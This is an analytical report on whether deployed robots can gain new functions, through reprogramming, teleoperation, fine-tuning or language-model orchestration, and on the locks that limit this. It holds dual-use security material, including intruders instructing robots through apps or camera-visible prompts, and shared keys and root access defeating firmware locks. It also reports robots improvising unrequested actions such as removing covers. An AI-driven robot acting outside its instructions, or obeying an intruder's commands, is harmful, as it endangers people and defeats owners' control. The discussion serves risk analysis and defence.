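Offline programming moves much of the work to a computer simulation, so the robot can continue its old job in the meantime. The real workplace rarely matches the simulation exactly, so a technician has to correct positions on site. According to AMT, an association of manufacturing technology companies, ABB claims that its latest simulation software cuts setup and commissioning time by up to 80%. That is the supplier's best case, so the average saving would be smaller.

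Many arms also need fixtures, which hold each part in the same place, and a fixture made for one part may not fit the next. Robotic welding requires very consistent parts, according to The Fabricator's *Evolution of robot programming*. NIST says that arms working beside people reduce the need for custom fixtures and can perform tasks with minimal programming. But *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* (2026) finds that even minor changes to a product still require significant manual adjustment. Easier menus help a beginner enter a program, but the part must still be where the program expects it.

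Staff then have to check the new program against the layout of the robot's workplace and confirm that it works before they can trust it in production, according to *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026). Software can do some of this checking. *RoboCritics* (2026) tested automatic reviewers that examine AI-written programs for excessive joint speed, collisions and places where the arm could pinch someone.

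Pan and colleagues reported in 2012 that programming a robot for a sixteen-hour welding job took about eight months. At 160 working hours a month, that is about 80 hours of programming for each hour of welding. Route Fifty's *What does it take to build agile robots?* (2016) cites a NIST estimate that programming accounts for 45 to 60% of the cost of deploying a robot in a factory.

More recent figures depend on what they include. NIST's *Agility Performance of Robotic Systems*, a project page updated in April 2026, says that programming a robot for a new task often takes ten times as long as doing the task by hand. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) estimates that electronics factories need 4 to 8 weeks to reconfigure, program and validate a line for each new product model. That figure is used in an economic model and covers the whole production line. *Augmented Reality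 Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) says that companies launch a new product model every 9 to 12 months, so the changeover would take 8 to 21% of each product cycle. Less output is lost if the old line keeps running while engineers prepare the new one.

Writing the code alone can take much less time. In *CaP-X* (2026), experienced programmers needed a few hours to write working code for lifting or stacking a cube. An AI agent took about 2 minutes per trial, but it could monitor its progress and recover from mistakes, whereas the programmers' code did not change as it ran. Neither the programmers nor the agent had to build fixtures or halt a production line.

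Prices follow the same pattern. *How much do robots cost*, a guide from the robot maker Standard Bots, puts six-joint industrial arms at $50,000 and up, complete systems at $150,000 and up, and a four- to five-day ABB programming course at $2,700 to $3,000. The basic knowledge therefore costs a small fraction as much as the robot, and most of the expense lies in making a particular installation work dependably.

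### How NIST measures agility

Before they buy a robot, manufacturers would like to know how easily it can change tasks. NIST researchers call this agility. *Assessing Industrial Robot agility through international competitions* (Downs, Kootbally and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the ability "to succeed in an environment of continuous and unpredictable change" by reacting efficiently and effectively. The paper proposes measuring the cycle time for one unit of work, the planning time before the robot acts, and the changeover time from one product to another.

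NIST tests such measures in an annual competition, ARIAC, which began in 2017. Teams write control software for simulated robots that collect parts into kits, and the organisers disrupt the work. In the 2020 competition, each team had to use the same software for every trial. A gripper could drop a part, all sensors could fail for a while, people could walk through the workplace, or an urgent order could interrupt the current one.

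The score combines three quantities. The cost factor *CF* is a baseline cost divided by the cost of the team's system, mainly its sensors. The completion score *CS* gives up to four points for each part in a kit. The efficiency factor *EF* is the average time of all teams divided by the team's own time. For a trial with a first order and an urgent second one, the ranking score is:

*RS* = *CF* × average(*CS*) + *EF*₁*CS*₁ + 3*EF*₂*CS*₂

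Suppose each order is a kit of five parts, worth 20 points. A team that completes both kits perfectly, at baseline cost and average speed, scores 20 + 20 + 60 = 100. Taking twice the average time lowers the score to 90 if the delay is on the first order, and to 70 if it is on the urgent order, so robots that switch to it quickly score higher.

In the first year, one team exploited the scoring by using a single sensor and guessing where the parts would be. The organisers changed the cost formula and added human judges. Even with that correction, a high score shows only that a robot can cope with changes within a known family of tasks. NIST's *ARIAC 2025* covers assembly as well as kits, but a robot that does both well might still be unable to do a different kind of task, such as painting a door.

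IEEE's proposed *Standard for Measuring Robot Agility* would cover ten aspects of agility, including how easily an owner can reconfigure a robot's hardware and software. IEEE approved the project in September 2020 but has not yet published the standard. If buyers start demanding high agility scores, makers will have a commercial reason to lower the barriers that the fixed-function claim depends on.

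### A remote operator instead of a new skill

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, can give the robot a new function without a new program. The operator looks through the robot's cameras, decides what to do and steers. For example, the robot does not need to be taught to recognise a carton if the operator can recognise it and the robot's hands can hold it.

A remote operator is still limited by the robot's body, and also by the delay in the connection. If video and commands take 0.3 seconds in total and the operator needs 0.5 seconds to react, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.8 metres before it responds to an obstacle. Operators can compensate by moving the robot slowly. Fine work is harder, especially if they cannot feel what the robot is touching.

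Labour costs limit teleoperation as a business. Ten humanoids that need constant steering require ten operators on every shift, so the employer saves little labour. This cost hardly matters for a task that only needs to be done once. Recordings of the operator's movements can also be used to train a robot to do the task without an operator.

The flaws in DJI's vacuums and the Vision 60 let strangers watch live video and steer the machines, so an intruder could have used either one for a new purpose without writing a robot program. Steering thousands of vacuums individually would take thousands of people, although one person could send them all the same command. The owner can end this kind of misuse by cutting whichever connection the intruder is using.

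### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016, a gunman shot 12 police officers at a protest in Dallas, Texas, killing five. Police cornered him, and CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) describes a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation. *Bomb Robots* (2016), a report from the next day by the radio station KALW, puts the standoff at five hours.

The police chief, David Brown, asked his tactical team for a plan that would not expose another officer to gunfire. The team proposed using their remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive. Brown approved the plan, and the explosion killed the suspect. Brown later said his officers had "improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes". Experts told The Texas Tribune that US police had never before used a robot to kill someone.

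The department had not prepared for this use. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* reports on 12 pages of records that the site obtained under Texas's freedom of information law. Nothing in the training materials suggested that the police or the manufacturer had considered using the robot this way, and the records indicate that the department had acquired it only two months earlier.

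The 15 to 20 minutes cover only the time it took to devise the plan. The police already had a working robot, people who could operate it, and access to explosives, and the suspect was confined to one area. The robot could already carry an object to a chosen place, so its new function came from a different load and purpose, with a human operator supplying the judgement.

The journalist Cyrus Farivar said in The World's *Using a robot's bomb to kill* (2016) that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had already pioneered the use of such robots to deliver bombs. He saw the Dallas case as another example of police adopting military methods. DW reported that civil liberties advocates worried about the precedent. Brown said the decision "wasn't an ethical dilemma for me", and in The Washington Times (2016) he replied that his critics were not the ones whose lives were at risk.

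Part of this debate is about whether lethal force was justified, a question that would also arise if an officer had fired a rifle. Using a robot also raises the question of how distance affects the decision to use force. Force is easier to choose when it puts no officer in danger, but officers who are out of danger can also wait longer before using it. The Dallas case cannot show which effect is stronger in general.

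The robot's lawful owner made the change, which matters for the fixed-function claim. A firewall would not have prevented it, and a maker's pledge not to arm its robots would not by itself have bound the police.

### Whether harm is easier than useful work

The figures on reprogramming cover useful work and may be a poor guide to harmful functions. The Dallas case suggests that harmful functions may be much easier to add, because they need less precision and reliability.

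Tasks are harder for robots when they require more precision. NIST (2026) describes a test in which robots put a peg into smaller and smaller holes. A robot that only has to knock over a shelf can miss by several centimetres and still succeed.

Useful work also has to succeed repeatedly. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the robot completes the whole task only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time, which is too unreliable for most factories. Someone who needs only one success can use a much less reliable robot. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of at least one success. This person can also skip the fixtures and validation and ignore downtime, which together account for much of the cost of a normal changeover.

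Some harms do not require a new movement. Someone can spy on a home through a robot vacuum while it drives its usual route, and a robot arm can injure a person with the same swing it uses to move parts.

The calculation holds, however, only if failed attempts have no consequences. A failure may damage the robot or alert its owner, as the errors in Triton alerted the petrochemical plant, and either prevents a second attempt. Harm that has to stay hidden can also require great precision, as the small deviations in the ABB arm's path did. Stuxnet's makers had to know the equipment at one plant in detail.

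The surroundings can also make it harder for a robot to harm someone. An integrator arranges a workplace so that every part is where the robot's program requires it, but a person under attack can move away, close a door or press the emergency stop. Dallas was unusual because the police had already confined the suspect.

The objection therefore holds for crude harm that needs to succeed only once, but it is much weaker for harm that must be hidden, selective or repeated. A humanoid that needs months of preparation to fold laundry reliably may already be able to push someone down a flight of stairs, so its slow progress with laundry is not evidence that it is safe near stairs.

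## Teaching a deployed robot a new skill

The second premise of the fixed-function claim is that teaching a robot a new skill takes a lot of work. This is still true of much conventional programming, but training can now replace part of that work. A person repeatedly performs the task with the robot, and a computer adjusts a neural network until it produces similar movements. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a robot can learn a rough version of a simple skill in minutes or hours, but that a version that works all day takes much longer.

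### From a camera image to a second of movement

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a network that links images to text, such as a photograph to its description. Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots, so that it also links images and instructions to movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from the company Physical Intelligence. The model has about 5 billion weights, of which 860 million belong to an "action expert", a smaller network that generates the movements.

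The model receives images from up to four cameras, up to six earlier frames from each as a short-term memory, the positions of the robot's joints, and a text instruction. The instruction gives the task, such as peeling vegetables, and the next step, such as picking up the peeler. It can also specify speed and quality. The action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them in five rounds until they form a plausible movement.

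The result is a list of 50 steps, each with target positions for the joints or the gripper. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 steps a second, so the list covers one second of movement. The robot completes only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a newer list, so new images influence its movements every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The motion controller follows these targets as usual.

The robot can do this calculation without a distant server. Google DeepMind (2025) released a version of its Gemini Robotics model that runs on the robot. Its *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* reports that this version performed about as well as the company's flagship model. NVIDIA describes a workflow that ends with a retrained model on the robot's own computer. At two bytes per weight, a model with 5 billion weights occupies about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a good graphics card. Cutting the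 robot's internet connection therefore does not remove the skill, just as it does not remove a finished program.

### How demonstrations change the model

A demonstration records the camera and joint-sensor readings and how the person moved the robot. For each moment in the recording, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the person's next movements more probable. In symbols, it increases the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *c*), where *a* is the recorded sequence of movements, *o* is the recent images and joint positions, and *c* is the text.

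Training the model to predict one best movement would be simpler, but this fails when people do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach around a vase on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the vase. A model that builds its movement from random numbers can learn both routes and follow one of them.

Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on a smaller set of data for a new task. It can change all the weights or add a small correction to them. One common correction, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a table of weights *W* unchanged and learns two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A*, those two tables together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

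Imitation has a weakness that more training on the same recordings does not cure. If the gripper lands a centimetre away from where the person put it, the next image differs from everything in the recordings, and the next movement may be worse still. The robot can learn to recover from such errors by practising. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, tested a method that needs only one demonstration to begin with:

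1. Fine-tuning on the demonstration gives the model a rough idea of the task.
2. The researchers freeze this model and let the robot try the task repeatedly.
3. A small second network modifies the movements that the model proposes, and a third estimates which modifications lead to success.

The robot's only feedback is whether it completed the task in time. Early successes are rare, so training repeats them more often than failures. Without the demonstration, the robot never succeeded in simulation, so it had nothing to learn from.

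### What the makers report

Generalist's *GEN-1*, a company announcement from April 2026, reports an average success rate of 99% at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums after about an hour of robot data for each task. The company's previous model averaged 64% on these tasks, and a model without any earlier training averaged 19%. Most of the ability therefore came from the earlier general training, without which an hour of new data would not be enough. That training used half a million hours of recordings, mainly of people wearing inexpensive sensors. The announcement also says that not every task the company tried reached 99%.

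Four months later, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a robot that could attempt a new task without any change to its weights. A person places a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the model's 30-second memory. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. This rose to 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations. The training changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that it adjusted existing abilities more than it built new ones. Generalist does not give the number of trials behind these success rates.

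Google DeepMind says developers can adapt its on-device model with 50 to 100 demonstrations, and it tested this on seven tasks that require dexterity. NVIDIA tested an early version of its GR00T model on a real GR-1 humanoid with different amounts of training data. The robot succeeded 42.6% of the time with a tenth of the available data and 76.8% with all of it. An older method that starts without broad training succeeded 10.2% and 46.4% of the time with the same amounts. GR00T therefore did nearly as well with a tenth of the data as the older method did with all of it.

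Physical Intelligence makes the strongest claim, that its robots can do some tasks for which nobody collected demonstrations. Ai and colleagues put the success rate at 60 to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, compared with often more than 90% for tasks in the training data. They admit that they can hardly tell which tasks are truly new, because the training data are so large. *π0.7* (2026), the company's own summary, gives the example of a robot that learned to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. A long search of the data found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer, as well as some from a public collection. These looked quite different from the new task, but they meant that the appliance was not entirely new to the robot.

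### What outside tests found

Carnegie Mellon University researchers tested their method, one demonstration followed by practice, on π0.5, an earlier model made by Physical Intelligence. On ten simulated household tasks in the LIBERO-Long benchmark, the untuned model succeeded 0% of the time. One demonstration raised this to 33.5%, and practice then raised it to 91.2%.

*Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) reports 92.4% for π0.5 on the same group of tasks after fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but practice may replace most of the extra demonstrations. The benchmark matters at least as much. With the same amount of demonstration data, π0.5 averaged 96.9% across all LIBERO tasks and 41.4% on RoboCasa, which simulates more varied kitchens.

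Kowshik and colleagues also tried RoboCasa and reached an average success rate of 89.3% across three tasks with one demonstration and practice. That average excludes a fourth task, loading a cup and a bowl into a dishwasher and closing it, which the robot never completed with any method. Including this task would lower the average to 67%.

A tuned model's score is also weak evidence of how the same model would perform without tuning. *MESA* (2026), another simulated benchmark, found that untuned π0.5 completed 1.77% of the intermediate steps in its tasks, and two related models did worse. These models had learned from real camera images, so the switch to simulated images may explain part of the failure. *MESA* does not rank the models on such low figures.

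Tests on real robots avoid that problem. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave 30 table-top tasks to four types of robot arm, with ten trials per task. They fine-tuned π0.5 separately for every task, using up to 1,000 demonstrations and about a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. It succeeded in about 43% of trials. An older model from the same company, π0 from 2024, succeeded in 28% with the same data. When volunteers trained one π0.5 model per type of robot on about 50 demonstrations of each task, π0.5's success rate fell to 18%.

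Success rates varied widely around this average. The separately tuned models stacked bowls and turned on a tap in all ten trials, but never made a sandwich, watered a plant or wiped a table. They also never pressed three coloured buttons in order. Such tasks are hard for a model that receives only the current image, because the scene looks much the same after the first button as after the second. π0.7's short-term memory addresses this weakness.

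The table sets the makers' results on real robots beside those of outsiders.

| Tester | Model, robot and task | Data for the new task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker: Ai and colleagues | π0.7, two UR5e arms, folding shirts | None for this task on this robot | 80% |
| Maker: Generalist | GEN-1.5, ten short tasks | One demonstration, no training | 59% |
| Maker: Generalist | GEN-1.5, ten short tasks | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 83% |
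| Maker: Generalist | GEN-1, boxes, phones and vacuums | About 1 hour per task | 99% |
| Maker: NVIDIA | GR00T N1, GR-1 humanoid, four groups of tasks | A tenth of the data, then all of it | 42.6%, then 76.8% |
| Outside: Kowshik and colleagues | π0.5, two-armed YAM robot, sorting blocks and setting a plate | One demonstration per task | 40% and 27%, 15 trials each |
| Outside: Kowshik and colleagues | The same | One demonstration and about 6 hours of practice | 67% and 80%, 15 trials each |
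| Outside: Yakefu and colleagues | π0.5, four types of arm, 30 tasks | Up to 1,000 demonstrations per task | 43%, 300 trials |
| Outside: Yakefu and colleagues | The same | About 50 demonstrations per task | 18%, 300 trials |

Makers report higher figures, but the table cannshow how much of the gap comes from better models, easier tasks or favourable testing. Small samples add uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 15 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%.

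The person who sets up the trial can also influence the result. Yakefu and colleagues compared several kinds of tester, including a model's own developers, who had an incentive to score well. The developers found object positions that made the robot more likely to succeed and kept using them. The benchmark now overlays a reference photograph on the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match.

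### Changed objects, colours and wording

A robot that has learned to fold one shirt on one table may fail with a different shirt or table. Researchers test for this by changing something after training and measuring how much performance drops. Kowshik and colleagues did this with their simulated tasks and found that new colours, new textures and reworded instructions made little difference, which they attribute to the original model's broad training.

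Changes that required different movements reduced success far more. Swapping the starting positions of two objects cut average success on five tasks from 88.7% to 0%. Changing the target object's shape cut the average on four tasks from 92.5% to 29%. Success fell only slightly for a bowl that the robot could grip in the same way (98.7% to 90.7%), but almost to zero for two tasks with groceries. One demonstration may teach the robot where to reach but not which object it is reaching for.

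Gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice recovered most of the advantage of a model trained on 50 demonstrations, without recording any new ones. But the robot still could not work out a new grip for a different kind of object.

*X2Real* (2026) covers four fine-tuned models, including an internal model from the group that built the benchmark. All four did worse when conditions differed from those in their training. On tasks that require precise contact, such as plugging in a charger or turning a screw, the robots often completed some of the steps but almost never finished the task.

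Changes to the background seem less serious. When Yakefu and colleagues altered and partly covered the camera images from a typical run, the models' planned movements stayed largely the same. This test used stored images rather than new robot trials.

*MolmoB0T* (2026) argues that popular simulated benchmarks, including LIBERO, measure familiarity with particular objects and scenes more than the ability to do something new. If so, the 97% that π0.5 reached on LIBERO is weak evidence that it would work in an unfamiliar kitchen. *RoboArena* (2025) proposes a different test, in which evaluators at many sites compare pairs of untuned models on real robots. This covers more varied surroundings, but a comparison shows only which model is better, not whether either is good enough to use.

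### Moving a skill to another body

A skill would be harder to spread if every type of robot needed its own demonstrations. Ai and colleagues tested this with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier than the small arms on which the company had recorded most of its laundry folding. The company had no recordings of the UR5e arms folding laundry, yet π0.7 folded shirts with them in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with these arms, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts when they steered the robot themselves.

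On the small robot, people tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table. Instead of copying this movement, π0.7 lowered the larger gripper vertically, which suited the position of the arms. A separate model that generated pictures of the next stage of the task improved the result.

However, the model's training data already included other tasks on the UR5e and the same task on other robots, just not this task on the UR5e. An unfamiliar robot would probably need at least some data of its own. GEN-1's general training contained no robot data, so it had to learn both the task and how to control the robot from its hour of demonstrations.

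Transfer matters for repurposing because it lets someone teach a skill without having the deployed robot. Ai and colleagues suggest recording demonstrations on light, cheap arms and using the skill on strong industrial ones. Generalist accepts demonstrations that people record with a pair of handheld grippers and, in some cases, demonstrations from a simulation. NVIDIA trained its GR00T N1.6 model on data from several kinds of robot and, in *GR00T N1.6* (2025), reports tests on three of them, including the Unitree G1.

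### Whether the robot forgets its old work

New training can damage old skills because they all depend on the same weights. If a company retrains a warehouse robot only on folding shirts, the training does not penalise it for getting worse at handling crates. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old recordings into the new data reduces the risk, but a company that bought the robot may not have them.

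Generalist's observations suggest that light retraining preserves more of what a robot could already do. The fewer training steps GEN-1.5 had, the better it improvised when something unexpected happened, presumably because it stayed closer to its general training. Kowshik and colleagues froze the large model before practice began, and it still tolerated new colours and wording afterwards. Neither result measures how many old tasks a robot can no longer do.

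Forgetting is a weak barrier to repurposing, because an owner can save the old weights and load them again. With LoRA, the owner may only need to switch the correction off. A loss that nobody notices is more dangerous. Suppose the original training taught a robot to slow down near people, and all the new shirt-folding demonstrations took place in an empty room. The robot may then fold shirts well but approach people faster than before. A sensible owner repeats the old tests after every retraining and keeps speed limits outside the model.

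### From half a day of demonstrations to dependable service

Recording the data can take about half a working day. One hundred demonstrations of one minute each take 100 minutes, and putting the objects back takes perhaps another minute each time, for a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes. If one recording in six is unusable, getting 100 good ones takes 120 attempts, or four hours. The owner can then run the training overnight and film the robot doing its new task the next morning.

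Suppose the robot now succeeds 90% of the time and performs the task 500 times a day. It fails 50 times a day. If each failure takes three minutes to fix, somebody spends two and a half hours a day picking up shirts, freeing the gripper and restarting the robot. The robot may also have broken something. A demonstration video needs only one success, so it can look the same whether the robot succeeds 50% or 99.9% of the time.

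The remaining failures are hard to remove because they come from uncommon situations. If a shirt's sleeve gets caught in the collar once in 1,000 cycles, 100 demonstrations have only about a 10% chance of including it, but the deployed robot encounters it every other day. The owner has to wait for these cases, record them and retrain the model, or create them on purpose, which requires knowing what they are.

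Proving that the robot has improved also takes longer as it gets better. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least *p*, the owner needs enough successes in a row to bring *p*ⁿ below 0.05. The table assumes that no trial fails and that each takes two minutes, including the reset.

| Success rate | Failures in 500 cycles | Trials needed to prove it | Time for the trials |
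|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 29 | 1 hour |
| 99% | 5 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 99.9% | 0 or 1 on most days | 2,995 | 100 hours |

Retraining changes the model, so the owner has to repeat at least part of the test each time. At 99.9%, the test takes 25 times as long as the original demonstrations.

GEN-1's longest runs are impressive by this standard. Generalist's robots packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human help, which would support a success rate of at least 99.8%. Folding 86 shirts in a row would support a rate of at least 96.6%. Both figures assume that the company did not select its best runs to report, and that runs without human help contained no bad results.

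Companies that already use such robots still keep people ready to intervene. One customer of Physical Intelligence says that each new model works faster and succeeds more often, and that its remote intervention team now tires less, but it has kept the team. One person can help many robots if each needs help only occasionally, so a business can operate at a success rate that would be unacceptable without staff, but the robots then depend on a network connection.

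The second premise, that it is hard to give a deployed robot a new function, is therefore false for a rough version of a simple skill but still true for much work that must be done reliably. A rough version may be enough to cause crude harm, as with conventional programs.

### New functions from skills the robot already has

A robot can also acquire a function without learning any new movement. Suppose its software offers a language model a list of skills with short descriptions, such as opening a door, picking up an object, putting it down and turning a knob. A person asks for something that is not on the list. The language model then:

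1. breaks the request into steps,
2. chooses a skill for each step and fills in the object or place,
3. sends the first step to the robot, and
4. checks the result in the camera images before it continues or changes the plan.

No weights change. The language model uses its general knowledge to order the steps, which the robot carries out with its existing skills. The idea predates the current models. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) cites earlier work such as *Code as Policies*, in which a language model writes a program to control the robot, and *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, which ties the language model's suggestions to what the robot can do.

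A robot with 20 skills can combine them into 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences of five steps. Trying each one for a minute would take six years without a break, so a maker can test every skill and still leave almost all of the possible functions untested. Some combinations are dangerous even though their parts are not. For example, putting down a tea towel and turning a knob are each harmless, but together they can start a fire if the towel is on the stove and the knob controls the burner.

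π0.7 can combine skills in a similar way under spoken guidance. When Physical Intelligence's researchers simply asked it to load the air fryer, it completed only part of the task. When a person talked it through the steps, it did much better. The researchers then used these instructions to train a second model that gives the guidance itself, and the robot did the task alone. Nobody had steered its arms through the task at any point.

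BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain* quotes a researcher named Shi on an early air-fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. After about half an hour spent improving the explanation of the task, the success rate was 95%. This is one person's recollection of one task, but it shows that a little work can get a robot to do something it seemed unable to do, so a failed request on the first day is poor evidence that the function is out of reach.

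Making robots follow instructions better also removes an accidental safeguard. Earlier models often repeated what they had done in training instead of following an unusual request. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking robots to put dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish container, the opposite of what the training data showed. π0.7 followed the instruction much more often than its predecessors, so owners can no longer count on a robot's trained habits to stop a bad instruction.

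GEN-1.5 can combine demonstrations as well as instructions. Generalist put two recordings in the model's memory, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both in sequence and added connecting movements that were in neither recording. A person could build a library of short demonstrations and assemble new tasks from it without recording each task in full.

General language models can even steer a robot directly. *MESA* tested GPT-6.1-Sol, which had no training on the benchmark's tasks, as the controller of two simulated arms. The model received camera images and the arms' positions, and decided how to move the arms. It typically needed 13 minutes of computing for each minute of robot movement. That is too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup, but many tasks don't need them.

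Robots sometimes show new behaviour that nobody asked for. Robots that Generalist had trained to put a single block in a bowl sometimes began sorting blocks by colour, and one removed a sheet of paper that covered the bowl. The company calls such improvisation a strength but "at times a liability". Clearing obstacles is often useful, but a robot that does it could cause harm if the obstacle is a safety cover or somebody's medicine.

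### What still stops an owner or an intruder

A legitimate owner can obtain most of what retraining requires. NVIDIA (2026) offers GR00T N1.7 as a free download licensed for commercial use. According to a profile by Sacra, an investment research firm, Physical Intelligence opened a test service in October 2026 where developers upload their robot data and fine-tune a model on computers the company manages. A day of computing on eight graphics processors, as in *RoboChallenge*, would cost less than $600 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour.

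The owner's main remaining costs are testing, rare failures and the people who deal with those failures. The owner faces another obstacle if the maker has closed the robot to outside software, or if the robot's body cannot do the job.

An intruder can tolerate an unreliable skill but needs enough control over the robot's computer to replace or correct its model. The intruder can record demonstrations elsewhere, but Kowshik and colleagues' results suggest that a skill learned in a different room may fail when objects are in unfamiliar places. Six hours of practice on the target robot would be conspicuous, and an owner who noticed would have time to switch it off. Somebody would also have to put the objects back after each attempt.

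These difficulties largely disappear if the robot already has the necessary skills and accepts instructions in ordinary language. The intruder then needs only a way to instruct it, such as an app, a server or, as VicOne's leaflet showed, something in front of its camera. An intruder could therefore do much more with a household robot that its maker has already trained to open doors, carry objects and operate appliances than with a welding arm that has one stored program.

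## Locks, licences and legal duties that limit a change of function

The last premise of the fixed-function claim is that locks and rules stop people who are willing to do the work of changing a robot's function. A lock can stop anyone who lacks the key, but a rule affects only people who have something to lose by breaking it. A robot's owner and an intruder may want to make the same change, so every barrier needs to be tested against both.

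### How a robot checks its software

Signed firmware is built-in software that a robot installs only if it carries the maker's cryptographic signature. The maker runs the software through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. The maker then uses this number and a secret key to calculate the signature. The robot stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. When an update arrives, the robot calculates the file's hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it.

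A checksum can detect accidental errors in an update but does not stop deliberate changes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the Hypershell exoskeleton's updates had only a 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum misses about 1 in 65,536 random errors, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one, because this requires no secret key.

Secure boot repeats the signature check each time the robot starts. A small program built permanently into the processor checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. An intruder with root access could still bypass the installer and write altered software straight to the robot's storage, but the robot would not start it.

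An old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the robot also has to block downgrades. The signature check also may not cover everything that determines the robot's function. If the maker stores task programs or the weights of an AI model as ordinary data, a robot can start up with genuine firmware and then load a model that somebody has retrained. The maker could require signatures for these files too, but the owner of a factory arm would then need the maker's approval for every new program.

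### Paid functions and remote deactivation

A maker can sell robots with the same body at several prices and use software to control which functions each customer can use. Typically, the robot holds a licence file that the maker has signed for one serial number, and the software checks this file before it enables a function. This stops an ordinary buyer from using functions they have not paid for. But the body can already perform them, so a safety assessment based on the cheaper version's brochure may underestimate what the robot can do.

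Remote deactivation lets a maker switch off a stolen robot or one whose owner has broken the contract. The maker can send a command through its cloud service, but the command won't reach a robot that a thief keeps offline. Alternatively, the robot can be designed to stop working unless the maker renews its permission at set intervals, such as every 30 days. A stolen robot then stops within a month, but so does one that its owner has isolated for security or one whose maker has gone out of business.

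An intruder can also use deactivation against an owner. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention Akerbeltz, the first documented ransomware for industrial robots, which targeted machines from Universal Robots. Ransomware locks a machine until its owner pays. If a maker's server can deactivate a whole fleet, an intruder who took control of it could lock every customer's robots at once.

### How shared keys and root access defeat the locks

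Someone with root access can usually change the program that checks the licence, block the maker's deactivation command or load a different AI model. UniPwn gave outsiders this access through Unitree's shared keys. Makris published those keys on the social network X in July 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum, about two months before he and Finisterre disclosed the full attack.

Robots that share a key take an intruder much less work to compromise. Suppose extracting a key from one robot takes a week in a workshop. If 50,000 robots share that key, the work averages about 12 seconds per robot, whereas one intruder would need about 960 years to extract a separate key from each.

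Elaborate encryption does not solve this problem. Mayoral-Vilches calls the G1's two-layer system innovative, but he could remove the layer that uses the shared key offline, on a copy of the files, where the robot could not detect or interrupt the attempt. On the Hookii mower, a debugging service gave root access, without a key, to anyone who could reach it over the local network.

Secure start-up limits how long such an intrusion lasts, because a restart removes altered software. But if the flaw is in the genuine software, the intruder can exploit it again. Safety limits can survive root access if they are in a separate circuit, like the relay-based board on the ABB arm.

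### Owners who need to get past the locks

Owners may have good reasons to unlock a robot. Mayoral-Vilches said that people have to hack a Unitree robot to secure it, for example by disabling Bluetooth, and that this is "not uncommon" among robots. An owner may also want to replace a shared password, stop the status reports or fit a spare motor that the software rejects because the maker has not registered it.

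Some owners want to keep using a robot without its maker's servers. Valetudo, a free program for robot vacuums, replaces the vendor cloud on the models it supports, so commands and maps can stay on the home network. On many of these models, the owner must gain root access to install it. If the maker fixes the flaw that allows root access, it blocks both intruders and owners who want more privacy.

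Makers lock robots because they may be liable for injuries, want to protect trade secrets and deter theft, and earn money by selling features in tiers. EU law will also require some locks from January 2027. The safety argument for locks is strong for speed and force limits but hardly applies to status reports, since nobody gets hurt when an owner turns them off. A maker could therefore lock the safety processor and leave the rest of the robot open.

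A physical switch inside the casing would reconcile some of these interests. Pressing it could erase the maker's credentials and let the owner register their own signing key, after which the robot would permanently display that someone had unlocked it. A remote intruder could not press the switch, and if a dishonest employee did, the next buyer would at least see that the robot no longer ran only the maker's software.

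### The 2022 pledge against arming robots

Some makers have tried to rule out one function, use as a weapon, by public promise. In an open letter published on 6 October 2022 and quoted by Fortune (2022), Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and added that "we will not support others to do so". They argued that armed robots able to reach places where people live and work raise "new risks of harm and serious ethical issues".

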